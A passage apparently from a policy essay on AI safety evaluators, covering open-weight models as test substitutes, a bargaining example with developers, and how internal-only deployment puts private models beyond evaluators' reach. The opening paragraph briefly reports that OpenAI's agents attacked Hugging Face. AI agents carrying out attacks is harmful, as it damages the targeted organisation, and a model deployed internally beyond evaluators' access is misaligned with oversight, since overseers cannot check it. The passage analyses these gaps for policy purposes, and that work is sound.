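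Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. His objection is strongest for the most capable models. Making evaluators' work easier is a poor reason to release the weights of such a model, and a safety body that relies on testing open-weight models should be careful when it advises governments on whether to restrict their release. The supply of these models could shrink anyway, since Meta and Alibaba have already kept some recent models closed.

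Substitutes may also give developers an excuse. A company could tell legislators that open models pose more danger to the public and that the institute can already test those. In the earlier bargaining example, a law that reduced the developer's payoff from an untested launch to 10 gave the body 45 out of 100. Suppose the body then finds other work worth 20, but legislators drop the law as a result and the developer's payoff returns to 60. The body now gets only 30. The body can reduce this risk if its report on the substitute names the model it was refused and lists the questions it could not answer.

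None of these methods work on systems that a company uses only internally. METR could cover such agents in its Frontier Risk Report only because four developers gave it access. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, an open model that is six months behind the public frontier is nine months behind the company's private model. During those three months, an evaluator can examine the private model only if the company agrees or the law requires the company to allow it.
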